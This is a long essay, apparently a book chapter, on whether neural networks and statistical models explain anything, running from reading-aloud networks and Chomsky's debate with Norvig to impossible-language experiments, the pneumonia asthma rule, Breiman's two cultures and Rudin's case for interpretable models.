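By 1991 psychologists were having a similar argument about neural networks, and one of their main examples was reading aloud. According to the standard theory, people read aloud in two ways. They use rules linking letters to sounds, which is how they can pronounce made-up words like "slint", and they look up some words individually, because no rule gives the right answer for "yacht" or "colonel". In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland published a network with one hidden layer that learned to pronounce words without a dictionary or any rules, and they claimed that one way was enough to handle both kinds of word.

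Michael McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories. In an ordinary simulation, a psychologist starts with a theory and turns it into a program. The designer of a network chooses its layers, examples and training procedure, but training determines how the network performs the task. The designer can therefore build a successful model of reading without knowing how it works.

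McCloskey still thought networks could help researchers develop theories, and compared them with laboratory animals. Researchers can do things to a network that they could never do to a person, and perhaps generalise from the results. Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, objected that psychologists have a reason to generalise from rats, which share much of their physiology and evolutionary history with people, but no such reason to generalise from networks. Green also denied that running a network is an experiment, since the result follows mathematically from the program. That objection is weaker, because the result of a weather simulation also follows from its program, and forecasters still learn from running it.

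Max Coltheart, who had helped develop the two-route theory, distinguished two meanings of a network's "architecture". The first is the number of layers and how they connect, which the designer knows. The second is the functional architecture, such as whether the trained network uses one route or two, which psychologists want to know. In *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, he argued that the functional architecture is hard to discover and need not match the human one.

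In 1993 David Plaut and McClelland built an improved reading network and checked whether some of its 100 hidden units had specialised in irregular words, which would have made it in effect a two-route system. They found no sign of this. Coltheart pointed out that the roughly 3,000 training words included about 700 irregular ones, so the network could not have given each its own unit. With more hidden units it might have divided the work differently, and the designers had picked the number arbitrarily. He also worried that the random starting weights might determine which solution training finds. The NETtalk result offers some reassurance, because networks with different starting weights grouped letters and sounds in nearly the same way, but it doesn't show that people do the same.

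Even the network's successes were hard to interpret. It pronounced made-up words poorly in its 1989 version but well in its 1993 version. Its designers credited new feedback connections, which let the network settle into stable patterns. But Andrews noted in *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us* that they had also changed how they presented words to the network. The old inputs were overlapping three-letter fragments. The new network had a separate input unit for each letter or letter group in each position, and a separate output unit for each sound. Rule-based theories assume these same units, and Andrews thought they could account for the whole improvement, but finding out would require changing one thing at a time.

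Seidenberg replied to the general complaint in 1993 with a distinction, borrowed from Chomsky, between descriptive and explanatory theories. Descriptive theories organise experimental results and predict new ones, while explanatory theories derive the results from a few principles that researchers have independent reasons to accept. By this standard the two-route theory looks descriptive, since it assumes one route for each kind of word that people can read. Seidenberg's account started with general principles about how networks learn and added facts about English spelling.

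Irregular spellings slow readers down mainly when the word is rare. In the network, a single process produces this effect. Each time a word comes up in training, the weights shift slightly in its favour, so common irregular words shift them enough to overcome the usual pattern and rare ones don't. This explains the effect without requiring us to know what any hidden unit does, and researchers can test it by changing how often words appear in training.

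### What unit 123 is for

In 1998 the psychologist Christopher Green revived the complaint in an electronic journal, where it drew more than a dozen commentaries and replies. A shorter version, *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, starts with Gregor Mendel's genes. Mendel couldn't observe them, but each gene in his theory accounted for a particular trait. Likewise, the rule for attaching nouns in a symbolic model of grammar has an identifiable purpose. Without it, the model doesn't attach nouns to noun phrases, and its output is ungrammatical. The hidden unit h2 in the alarm network also has an identifiable purpose. If an engineer deletes it, the network goes wrong only when both sensors fire.

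Green then asked what justifies including "unit 123" in a large network. Probably nothing in particular justifies it, since the network would do about as well without it. If a network with 326 units matches human behaviour, nobody concludes that the mind has 326 of anything, because 325 or 350 units would have worked too.

Green imagined a historian who trains a network on the economic and political conditions before many uprisings. The network has 72 hidden units and correctly reproduces which uprisings became revolutions. When asked what the units represent, the historian can only say that together they represent the situation. Green thought this historian had learned very little about revolutions. He suspected that where networks succeeded and symbolic models failed, the networks' many extra adjustable numbers might have contributed as much as any real advantage of the approach.

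His solution was to treat the units as neurons, so that they would correspond to something. But designers would then have to make their networks consistent with what biologists know about neurons, and most networks aren't. For example, a typical unit excites some of the units it connects to and inhibits others, but few neurons in mammals do both.

Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, answered that Green was wrong about where to find the theory. Scientists put forward theories in articles, and a network is one of the tools they use to develop them. His best example was a network model of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. Patients confuse both words that look alike and words related in meaning. Plaut and Tim Shallice varied the number of units, the connections, the training procedure and the way they damaged the network, and the same mixture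 of errors kept appearing. In all the versions, familiar word meanings had become stable patterns, which the units settled into even from a slightly wrong start.

This is a good answer to the question about 326 units. Plaut and Shallice knew that the exact number didn't matter because they had changed it. They could also state their explanation in terms of stable patterns, without assigning a role to unit 123. But this took a lot of work after they had a network that fitted the data, and the historian hasn't done that work. Even Green agreed with Goldsmith and McCloskey that a simulation adds to knowledge once someone can interpret what happens inside it.

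### The dispute of 2011

At a 2011 symposium on minds and machines for the 150th anniversary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the success of statistical models. Chomsky granted that they had some successes, but he objected to a notion of success that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data", which he thought was new in the history of science. He compared it to simulating a bee's dance from statistics without trying to find out why the bee dances.

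Norvig wrote his essay in reply. He took Chomsky to be making five points.

*Engineering success is irrelevant to science.* Norvig agreed that a working product isn't the goal of science, but thought it was evidence, though not proof, that the model behind it is partly right. The IBM recogniser suggests how weak such evidence can be, because its model correctly captured which words tend to occur together but revealed little about how people put sentences together.

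To answer the objection that accurate description is just butterfly collecting, Norvig looked through an issue each of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science. He judged every item to be more about modelling the world accurately than about providing insight, although he admitted that he might be biased. Chomsky had argued in a 2010 lecture that nobody would study bees by filming swarms and running statistics on the film. The linguist Mark Liberman responded in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* (2011). Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for decoding the bees' dance, began his work because a laboratory scientist had "proved" that bees are colour-blind, which von Frisch didn't believe after watching them among flowers. His student Martin Lindauer logged one bee's activities over all 25 days of its life. Liberman thought their field could have used much more data.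 A reader added that Johannes Kepler found his laws of planetary motion by fitting Tycho Brahe's observations, and Isaac Newton explained them later. Kepler's case shows why both description and explanation matter, since Newton needed Kepler's laws but they didn't include gravity.

Norvig conceded the most to the criticism that statistical models are incomprehensible. He agreed that a model with billions of parameters can be hard to make sense of, and that nobody can understand one by inspecting each value. He thought people could still learn from where the model succeeds and fails, and from how its performance changes with more data. Plaut and Shallice had learned about dyslexia in much the same way.

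Chomsky objected that the models work in the wrong way. He held that a speaker starts with a meaning, turns it into a tree of phrases and then puts the words in order, without using probabilities. Norvig replied that listeners have a different task, which does involve probability. They have to work out from a noisy, ambiguous signal what the speaker most likely meant.

In 1967 Mark Gold proved that no learner can be certain of identifying every language in certain large classes from example sentences alone. Some critics took this to mean that statistical models can't learn language, but Norvig thought it had little to do with children, who don't need to be certain. In 1969 James Horning proved that a learner can identify probabilistic grammars of a common type to within any small error. Chomsky had also doubted that a child could learn a billion parameters in 100 million seconds, or about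 three years. Norvig pointed out that nobody learns parameters one at a time, and each step of gradient descent adjusts them all.

Chomsky and Norvig had a disagreement underlying these points, about when to give up simplicity. Norvig's essay took its title from the statistician Leo Breiman's two cultures. In Breiman's terms, Chomsky objected most to models that predict well without claiming to resemble the process that produced the data. Chomsky's 1981 theory explained many differences between languages with a few switches. One setting of a switch lets Spanish speakers drop the pronoun and say "Tengo hambre" (literally "have hunger"), and the opposite setting requires English speakers to include it, as in "I'm hungry". Norvig objected that English speakers sometimes drop pronouns too, and that a theory shouldn't stay simple by ignoring what people say.

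### Two tests of the argument

Norvig's spelling counts, by which "i before e" does better without its exception, seem to show a table beating a human rule. The letters "ie" have a probability of 0.0177 and "ei" has 0.0046, so always writing "ie" is right in 0.0177 / (0.0177 + 0.0046) = 79.4% of cases. The rule with "except after c" is right for "cei" (0.0005) and for "ie" after any other letter (0.0163), which gives

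(0.0005 + 0.0163) / 0.0223 = 75.3%

His table gives the second of these numbers as 0.163. That must be a misprint, because "ie" after other letters can't be more common than "ie" overall, and he uses 0.0163 in his calculation. With the misprinted value, the rule would appear to be right about 97% of the time.

The exception makes the rule less accurate because so many common words contain "cie". Norvig's examples are "science", "society", "ancient" and "species". But many teachers add that the rule applies only when the letters sound like "ee", which excludes all of these words except "species". Letter counts show that the rule fails, but they can't explain most of these failures because they don't include how the words sound. Norvig acknowledges that a larger table of letters could predict spelling far better without giving concise insight, which would require a model that represents sounds,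 syllables and the languages that words come from.

The other test dates from 1957, when Chomsky observed that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" isn't, although no English speaker had seen either. He took this to show that grammar can't depend on statistics. In 2001 Fernando Pereira trained a model on newspaper text, and it gave the first sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the second. Norvig worried that newspapers might have quoted Chomsky's sentence, so he repeated the test with a cruder model and books published from 1800 to 1954. The grammatical sentence was still about 10,000 times as probable.

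Pereira's model did better because it sorted words into categories that it learned from the data. Suppose "green ideas" never occurs in the text. The word "green" is often followed by words like "doors" and "leaves", and "ideas" appears in similar contexts to those words elsewhere, so the model gives "green ideas" a reasonable probability. It computes this probability from a few hidden quantities that nobody named in advance.

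These results refute the claim that statistics can't separate the two sentences, and so weaken the charge that statistical models can't learn grammar, but not the charge that they provide no insight. A ratio of 200,000 also doesn't mean that the model has a concept of grammar. Both sentences are far less probable than "Effective green products sell well", so the probabilities depend on meaning as well as grammar. Norvig considers that an advantage, since people notice both. It is a problem for a linguist who wants to know which sentences are grammatical, because a common mistake can be more probable than a grammatical sentence that makes no sense.

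Norvig's essay has a better example of what Chomsky wanted. When the judges of the US Supreme Court meet, each shakes hands with all the others. A table can list the number of handshakes for zero to nine judges, ending with 36, and the formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2 gives the same ten numbers. Norvig counts them as the same theory because they agree in every case. But if Congress adds a tenth judge, the formula gives 45, while the table has no entry for ten, even though it fits the existing data perfectly. The reasoning behind the formula also shows why the answer is 45. Each of *n* people shakes *n* − 1 hands, and multiplying the two counts every handshake twice, so the formula divides by two.

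Neural networks fall somewhere between the two. They give answers, often good ones, for cases outside their training data, but without the reasoning behind them.

### Language models and impossible languages

Large language models made some of Chomsky's older arguments obsolete, because they write long, grammatical texts in which verbs agree with distant subjects. In March 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in the *New York Times* that ChatGPT and similar programs still explain nothing about human language, because they learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". The three believed that children are born with a "universal grammar" that limits which languages they can acquire.

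The psychologist Steven Piantadosi replied that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) cites him for the view that these networks are currently our best theories of language. McCloskey had denied that a network could be a theory.

Chomsky and his co-authors had made a testable claim and linked to just one experiment. In that 2020 experiment, Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks on distorted languages, including partly reversed sentences. The networks still learned to make verbs agree with their subjects.

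In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test, using about 100 million words of English, roughly what a child might hear. They distorted every sentence according to a rule, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version, five times with different random starts, and measured perplexity on 10,000 new sentences. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

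English did best in every comparison, but by very different margins:

- Shuffling each sentence at random gave the worst results. Shuffling all sentences of the same length in the same way was next.
- Shuffling within small groups of tokens did less harm, and groups of three did less than groups of five or ten.
- Reversing all or part of each sentence made only a small difference.
- In the "hop" languages, a marker for singular or plural came four words or four tokens after the verb instead of directly after it. The differences were minimal.

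Linguists regard rules that count words as impossible in human languages, so the hop languages are the closest to what Chomsky meant. A finer test measured how strongly each model predicted the marker. The models predicted it in the right place in all three versions, most strongly when it came directly after the verb.

Kallini and colleagues also tested how the models worked internally. They ran a model on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced some of its internal values with those from the plural version, and checked whether it now predicted the plural marker. This showed where the model stored the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. In all three versions of the model, the information was at the subject's position up to about the third of twelve layers and then moved to the position just before the marker. The model with the natural rule learned to do this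 sooner, after about 1,500 of 3,000 training steps. They called this shared mechanism a natural solution to an unnatural pattern. Chomsky could reply that he was objecting to exactly this kind of system, one that handles a counting rule with the same machinery as a normal rule.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended the test to nine languages, including Danish and Hebrew, with six distortions of each. The real language was easier for GPT-2 on average in only 28 of the 54 comparisons. Chance alone would give a result at least this far from 27 about 89% of the time. Shuffling neighbouring pairs made eight of the nine languages harder, but reversing whole sentences and swapping the first and third tokens each did so for only two. Russian and Italian were harder than any distorted version of the other seven languages.

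The two studies disagree about reversed English. Ziv and colleagues list differences in how they split the text, how much of it they used and how they set the learning rate, and acknowledge that these might change the results. Their total computing time also suggests that they trained each model only once, so some of the 54 results may be noise. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) contradicts Ziv and colleagues. It reports that GPT-2 reached a lower final loss on natural language (0.83) than on a language with an odd-or-even rule for negation (1.63) or a reversed one (1.81), but it also used only one run per language.

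Reversal is an unstable test because it leaves the best possible loss unchanged, so any difference comes from the learner or from how the experimenters prepared the text. Suppose a language has three sentences: "dogs bark" (probability 1/2), "dogs sleep" (1/4) and "cats sleep" (1/4). Reading forwards, a perfect predictor gives "dogs" 3/4 and then "bark" 2/3, which multiply to 1/2. Reading backwards, it gives "bark" 1/2 and then "dogs" 1, which also multiply to 1/2. The same is true of every sentence, and of any distortion that someone could undo exactly. Random shuffling destroys information, so even a perfect predictor would do worse.

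Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, consider the whole line of research a failure for language models. They argue that GPT-2's difficulty with scrambled text proves little, because every learner is bad at something. They put more weight on the finding that it learns several impossible languages almost as easily as English, and add that it needs vastly more text than a child does. Their logic is sound, but they are defending a weaker claim than the one in the *New York Times*. The claim of "equal facility" is false for the fixed shuffles, which GPT-2 found much harder than English although they keep all the information. The evidence suggests that GPT-2 learns some languages more easily than others, but that these differences don't match the limits linguists attribute to people.

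Those limits are not well established either. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) states its main result in its title, but adds that linguists still lack a solid theory of what is impossible in human grammar. It accepts that models may learn impossible concepts from data that contain them, but calls this trivial because people can do the same. The evidence about people shows only that the brain's language areas become less active when people process impossible structures. Other researchers no longer ask whether the models are theories. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes using them to investigate where the boundary lies, which is close to the role McCloskey gave networks in 1991.

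Kallini and colleagues explain GPT-2's preferences by suggesting that it learns most easily when words that help to predict each other are close together, as they usually are in human languages. This would explain why shuffling within larger groups does more harm and why reversal does so little, since reversing a sentence leaves neighbours next to each other. The explanation fits less well with another of their languages, which separates all the neighbours by putting every second token first and the rest afterwards. GPT-2 learned that language nearly as well as English. Researchers can improve or reject this explanation by designing further languages, although so far they have tested it mainly on GPT-2, a model from 2019.

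## Accuracy against readability, 1997 to 2026

Chomsky wanted readable models because he was looking for an explanation of language. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home has a more practical reason to want them, because a model can do well on every test and still give dangerous advice. The best-known example comes from a pneumonia study that began in Pittsburgh in the 1990s.

### The asthma rule

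Many people with pneumonia can recover at home, which is cheaper and more comfortable than a hospital stay. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted a program that could identify these patients when they arrived. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, they used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network with eight hidden units, a program that learned if-then rules, and logistic regression, the one-unit model that sorted film reviews.

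Cooper and colleagues used each model to pick out the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of those patients had died. When the models picked about 30% of the patients, the death rate among them was below 1.5% for every model. No model differed significantly from logistic regression. Cooper and colleagues estimated that detecting a difference between logistic regression and another model would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the comparison. The smallest model used nine facts about a patient and ten fitted numbers, while the neural network used all 46 facts and about 600 weights.

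On these records, a hospital would have given up very little accuracy by choosing a readable model. Accounts of the study often quote a much larger gap in area under the curve (AUC), with 0.86 for the network against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

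The larger gap comes from a second set of 2,287 patients. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used this set to predict severe complications and emergencies as well as deaths. Their neural network model, an average of ten networks with 15,104 weights each, scored 0.863, and logistic regression scored 0.774. But logistic regression had scored 0.829 when trained on only half as many patients, and the researchers suspected that its method of selecting variables caused the drop. A set of 35 learned rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network model.

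The team nevertheless considered the network too risky to use on patients, for reasons that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. On one of the data sets, the rule-learning program had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually put asthmatics with pneumonia straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to see a doctor sooner. Another possible explanation is that doctors admitted asthmatics with milder pneumonia. A program that used the pattern to decide who could go home might have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

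The network had presumably learned the same pattern from the same kind of data. The team knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining it without the asthma variable, but they worried more about patterns that the rules hadn't revealed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, in which case the network might recommend sending them home too. Nobody could check this by reading the weights. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but it had a single weight for asthma, which a person could change.

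The team was probably right to worry. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, wrote in a 2017 AAAS conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the researchers now believed the network had also learned to treat chest pain and heart disease as signs of lower risk. The rule-learning program had no rules about either, so a readable model had missed these patterns too.

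Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Asthmatics in the test set had received the same intensive care, so the asthma rule made the predictions more accurate. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, who built the rule-based model, had recognised the general difficulty in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). All their patients had been in hospital, so they had to assume that those who did well there would also do well at home. The 2005 study's estimate that the network could save about 1.5 billion dollars a year by reducing admissions relied on a similar assumption.

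Whether the asthma pattern counts as a mistake depends on who is using the model. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model is right for an insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under the treatment they actually receive.

### Curves that a doctor can redraw

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that was as accurate as the complex ones but in which a doctor could find and correct patterns like this. They used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each variable:

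score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(temperature) + …

risk = sigmoid(score)

Logistic regression has the same form, except that each contribution is a weight multiplied by the variable, so its graph is a straight line, while the additive model allows any curve. The computer builds each curve from many small decision trees, and a doctor can view it as a graph. The full pneumonia model also had ten terms for pairs of variables, such as age and cancer, which people can view as coloured maps.

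In this model, being under 50 lowers the score by about 0.27, being 86 raises it by 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C raises it by 1 or more. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. An otherwise average patient aged 86 with such a fever therefore scores −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, a risk of 30%. A patient aged 40 with the same fever scores −1.47, a risk of 19%. These contributions are a faithful explanation because the model calculates the risk from their sum.

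Caruana and colleagues tested the models on the 1987–88 pneumonia records and on a newer task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. They compared the models with random forests and boosted trees, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
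| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive models did as well as the complex ones on both tasks. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues say that 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia records, slightly more than the additive model's 0.014.

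The asthma graph again showed a lower risk for asthmatics. A doctor can remove this effect by setting asthma's contribution to zero, or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. The data don't show how far to raise it, because they include no asthmatics treated at home. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The heart rate graph had a gap because hospitals had entered any rate between about 40 and 120 as zero, meaning "normal".

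Editing a graph isn't always enough. Caruana and colleagues warn that variables overlap, so adding or removing one and retraining the model can change the graphs of the others. If someone deleted asthma and retrained the model, part of its effect could shift to a related variable such as wheezing.

The model for the second task explains individual predictions well, but a full explanation of it would be too long for most people to read. The task had 3,956 variables, and the finished model had more than 4,400 terms. For a single patient, a doctor can sort the contributions by size and read the largest. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning, mainly because of a long record of hospital stays, including 19 in the previous year. But looking for another rule like the asthma one would mean going through thousands of graphs.

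### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman took the opposite view of what to do when accuracy and readability conflict. He had left university teaching and spent 13 years as a consultant, working on problems such as forecasting smog and identifying toxic chemicals. After he joined Berkeley's statistics department in 1980, he was surprised that nearly every article in the leading journals began by assuming that a particular kind of formula had produced the data.

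Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to what he called the data modelling culture. They chose a formula, often a simple one such as a weighted sum, fitted its numbers to the data, and read the results as facts about the world. The other 2%, along with many people in other fields, belonged to the algorithmic modelling culture. They treated the process that produced the data as unknown, used whichever model predicted best, and judged it on new data.

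Breiman's main complaint was that a fitted formula describes nature only if nature works roughly like the formula, and statisticians rarely checked whether it did. The usual checks were also weak. When he generated artificial data with seven variables and a known amount of curvature, the standard tests didn't reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. He thought a model's accuracy in predicting new cases was a much better test.

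He accepted that the best predictors were hard to read. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and illustrated this with a study of delays in criminal trials. He had shown a large tree to a group of Colorado judges, and one of its questions was whether a case came from District N, where delays were longer. As he left, he heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in District N were dragging their feet.

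Leo Breiman gave decision trees only a B for prediction, and gave his own invention, the random forest, an A+. A random forest grows perhaps a hundred trees, each from a random sample of the data and with only a few randomly chosen variables available for each question, and combines their votes. No one can follow a hundred trees at once, so he gave forests an F for interpretability.

Breiman argued that people who wanted a readable model in order to learn about the world could learn more by testing an accurate model from outside than by reading an inaccurate one. He therefore thought they were wrong to frame the problem as a choice between accuracy and readability.

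### Variables 12 and 17

His main example was a set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 variables for each patient. Predicting that everyone would survive is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression was wrong 17.4% of the time and a random forest 12.3%, or about 27 patients compared with 19.

To find out which variables the forest relied on, Breiman used what statisticians now call permutation importance:

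1. Each tree grows from a random sample that leaves out some of the patients. Run those patients through the tree and count its errors.
2. Shuffle the values of one variable among them, so that each patient has someone else's value, and run them through again.
3. Add up the extra errors over all the trees. The more errors the shuffling causes, the more the forest depends on that variable.

Variables 12 and 17 stood out. A random forest that used either one alone was wrong 14.3% of the time, and a forest that used both was no more accurate. The two variables were highly correlated, so either could replace the other.

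This overlap had already made variable 12 look unreliable. The original analysis of these patients had selected four variables, including number 12. In 1983 Persi Diaconis and Brad Efron repeated the selection on 500 random resamples of the same patients. None of the four appeared in more than 60% of the selections, so they concluded that nobody should take those variables too seriously. Breiman explained that once a model includes either variable 12 or 17, adding the other hardly improves it. Each selection therefore tends to include only one of them, and neither looks reliable. Deleting one and refitting the model would also hide its importance, because the new model would use the other instead. Shuffling a variable's values works better because the trees stay the same, so a tree that uses variable 12 gets a wrong value and can't switch to 17.

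The usual way of reading the logistic regression would have been misleading. Variables 7 and 11 had the largest weights relative to their uncertainty, but a model using only those two was wrong 22.9% of the time, which is worse than predicting that everyone will survive.

But Breiman also reported a result that supports using readable models. Logistic regression with variable 12 alone was wrong only 15.7% of the time. It beat the version with all 19 variables and achieved more than half of the forest's improvement over the simplest forecast. That error rate is slightly too low, because he picked variable 12 after running the forest on all the patients. Even so, the forest had helped him find a model that anyone could read, much as Craven and Shavlik's networks had led to better decision trees.

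### One set of data, 32 networks

Breiman's next point was that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same crime. With 30 variables, for example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a simple formula. Many of these formulas usually have an error within 1% of the lowest, and each suggests that different variables matter.

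Neural networks have the same problem. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on simple data with three variables, starting from new random weights each time. He got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on new data, and wrote that each gave a different picture. Different weights don't always mean a different method. Swapping the two hidden units in the alarm network changes the list of weights but not what the network computes, and the NETtalk networks organised their task similarly despite having unrelated weights. But sometimes the methods do differ, as with the alarm system that ignored sensor B and fitted the log of quiet days perfectly.

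Breiman found that removing 2% or 3% of the data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. The Colorado judges could follow every question in their tree, but a slightly different set of cases might have led to a different explanation for the delays. A readable model shows how it makes predictions, but not necessarily what causes the outcomes it predicts.

### Cox and Efron reply

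The journal printed several replies to the paper. David Cox, a leading British statistician, agreed that the direct approach is sometimes better, for instance for short-term economic forecasts. But he pointed out that people often need predictions for conditions that differ from those in the data. For example, they might want to know how the number of cancers in the United States would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Past records don't contain the answer, and Cox thought that such predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

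Breiman quoted this passage in his rejoinder and agreed with it, but he objected to what he took to be Cox's wider view, that statisticians should nearly always start with a formula. He thought this had become impossible in fields such as genetics, where researchers might have a few dozen patients and thousands of variables.

The pneumonia study shows why Cox's point matters. The hospitals wanted to know what would happen if they sent more patients home, but their records showed what happened to patients who had stayed. A forest with high accuracy on those records would have learned the asthma pattern. Permutation importance might have shown that asthma mattered to the model, but not that the direction of its effect was wrong for deciding whom to send home. Breiman's advice to trust the most accurate model works only when the new cases are like the old ones.

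Efron, who worked at Stanford, joked that at first glance the paper seemed to argue for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle", and that at second glance it still did. He argued that new methods tend to look better than old ones because their inventors choose the examples and put more effort into tuning them, and that complicated methods are harder to criticise than simple ones. He also questioned the hepatitis result. Variable 12 or 17 had appeared in 60% of the old resamples, but variable 19 had appeared in 59%, so it wasn't clear in what sense the first two were more important.

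Breiman admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of importance. He answered Efron's point about knobs by saying that a random forest has only one setting to adjust. That didn't really answer Efron, who meant all the numbers that a method fits to the data. Breiman also argued that science often moves from simple models to complex ones, as when physicists accepted general relativity, which is harder to understand than Newton's laws. The comparison favors forests too much, because the equations of general relativity fit on one line and a random forest can't be written that briefly.

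In the rejoinder, Breiman also describes a computer scientist who used large neural networks to choose shares for an investment company. When Breiman asked how he explained the networks to clients, the man said he fitted decision trees to their inputs and outputs and showed clients the trees. "Keeps them happy!" he said. Craven and Shavlik had used almost the same method, but they had measured how often the trees agreed with the networks.

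### Rudin turns the argument round

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University thinks people shouldn't use explanations like these for important decisions. In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin argued that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model it explains, since an explanation that was always right could replace the model. In Rudin's view, people accept these errors because they believe a readable model would be less accurate, but that belief is false for most tables of meaningful variables.

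Rudin had learned this from a project she began in 2007 to predict which manholes in New York would catch fire or explode. The project used trouble reports typed by dispatchers and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could read the simpler model, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and improve the predictions.

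*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains this with Breiman's own idea, the Rashomon effect, which he had used against people who believe in their formulas. Rudin argues that if very many models fit about equally well, some are likely to be simple.

The reasoning starts with noise, meaning that the same inputs can have different outcomes. Of two patients with identical records, one may die and the other recover. Because of noise, a complicated model can easily fit chance patterns in its training data and then do badly on new cases. Practitioners therefore restrict themselves to simpler kinds of model, a larger share of which perform about equally well. Simple functions can also approximate many complicated ones, as a smooth curve can follow a slightly wobbly one. If all the models close to a good complicated model are also good, one of them will often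 be simple.

A rough calculation shows one way noise produces ties. Suppose researchers test models on 1,000 new cases. Chance typically shifts a model's measured error by about 1.5 percentage points if the model is wrong 35% of the time, but by only 0.3 points if it is wrong 1% of the time. Far more models are therefore practically indistinguishable on the noisy task, where error rates are high.

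The argument makes a simple and accurate model likely in such cases, but doesn't guarantee one, and someone still has to find it. Rudin believes that Breiman underrated decision trees because he judged them all by CART, a program that he and three colleagues had published in 1984. CART chooses one question at a time, always the one that helps most at that step. The corridor alarm shows how this can fail. If all four cases are equally common, asking first about either sensor doesn't help, because the alarm should sound in half the cases whether or not that sensor has fired. A program that looks only one question ahead may therefore stop there, although a tree that checks both sensors is always right. Modern programs can search through whole trees, often in seconds or minutes, which was not feasible on the computers of 1984.

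Rudin's idea of simplicity is also broader than Breiman's, and includes additive models and any other model that fits on a sheet of paper. This difference accounts for much of their disagreement. Breiman was right that linear models and CART trees often lose accuracy, and the pneumonia results support Rudin's claim that better models can recover most of it while remaining readable.

### Predicting who will be arrested again

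Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker keeps the formula secret. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared it with simpler models on the records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. About 45% of them were arrested again within two years, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would be right about 55% of the time.

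| Method | Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | up to 137 items | about 65% |
| Complex model (a support vector machine) | 7 items | about 65% |
| Logistic regression | age and number of previous convictions | about 67% |

In the 2019 article, Rudin printed an even simpler model, which a computer had found by searching through possible lists of rules. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts none. Rudin reported that it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

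The comparison with COMPAS shows that secrecy and a long questionnaire gave the courts no extra accuracy on these records. It is weaker evidence about complexity, because nobody outside the company knows how complicated the formula is. The support vector machine is a better test of complexity, and it did no better than a linear formula with two variables. All of these models predict arrests, which depend partly on where the police look. A readable model still has that problem, but it lets a defendant's lawyer see that age counts heavily and argue about whether it should.

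### Beyond tables of named variables

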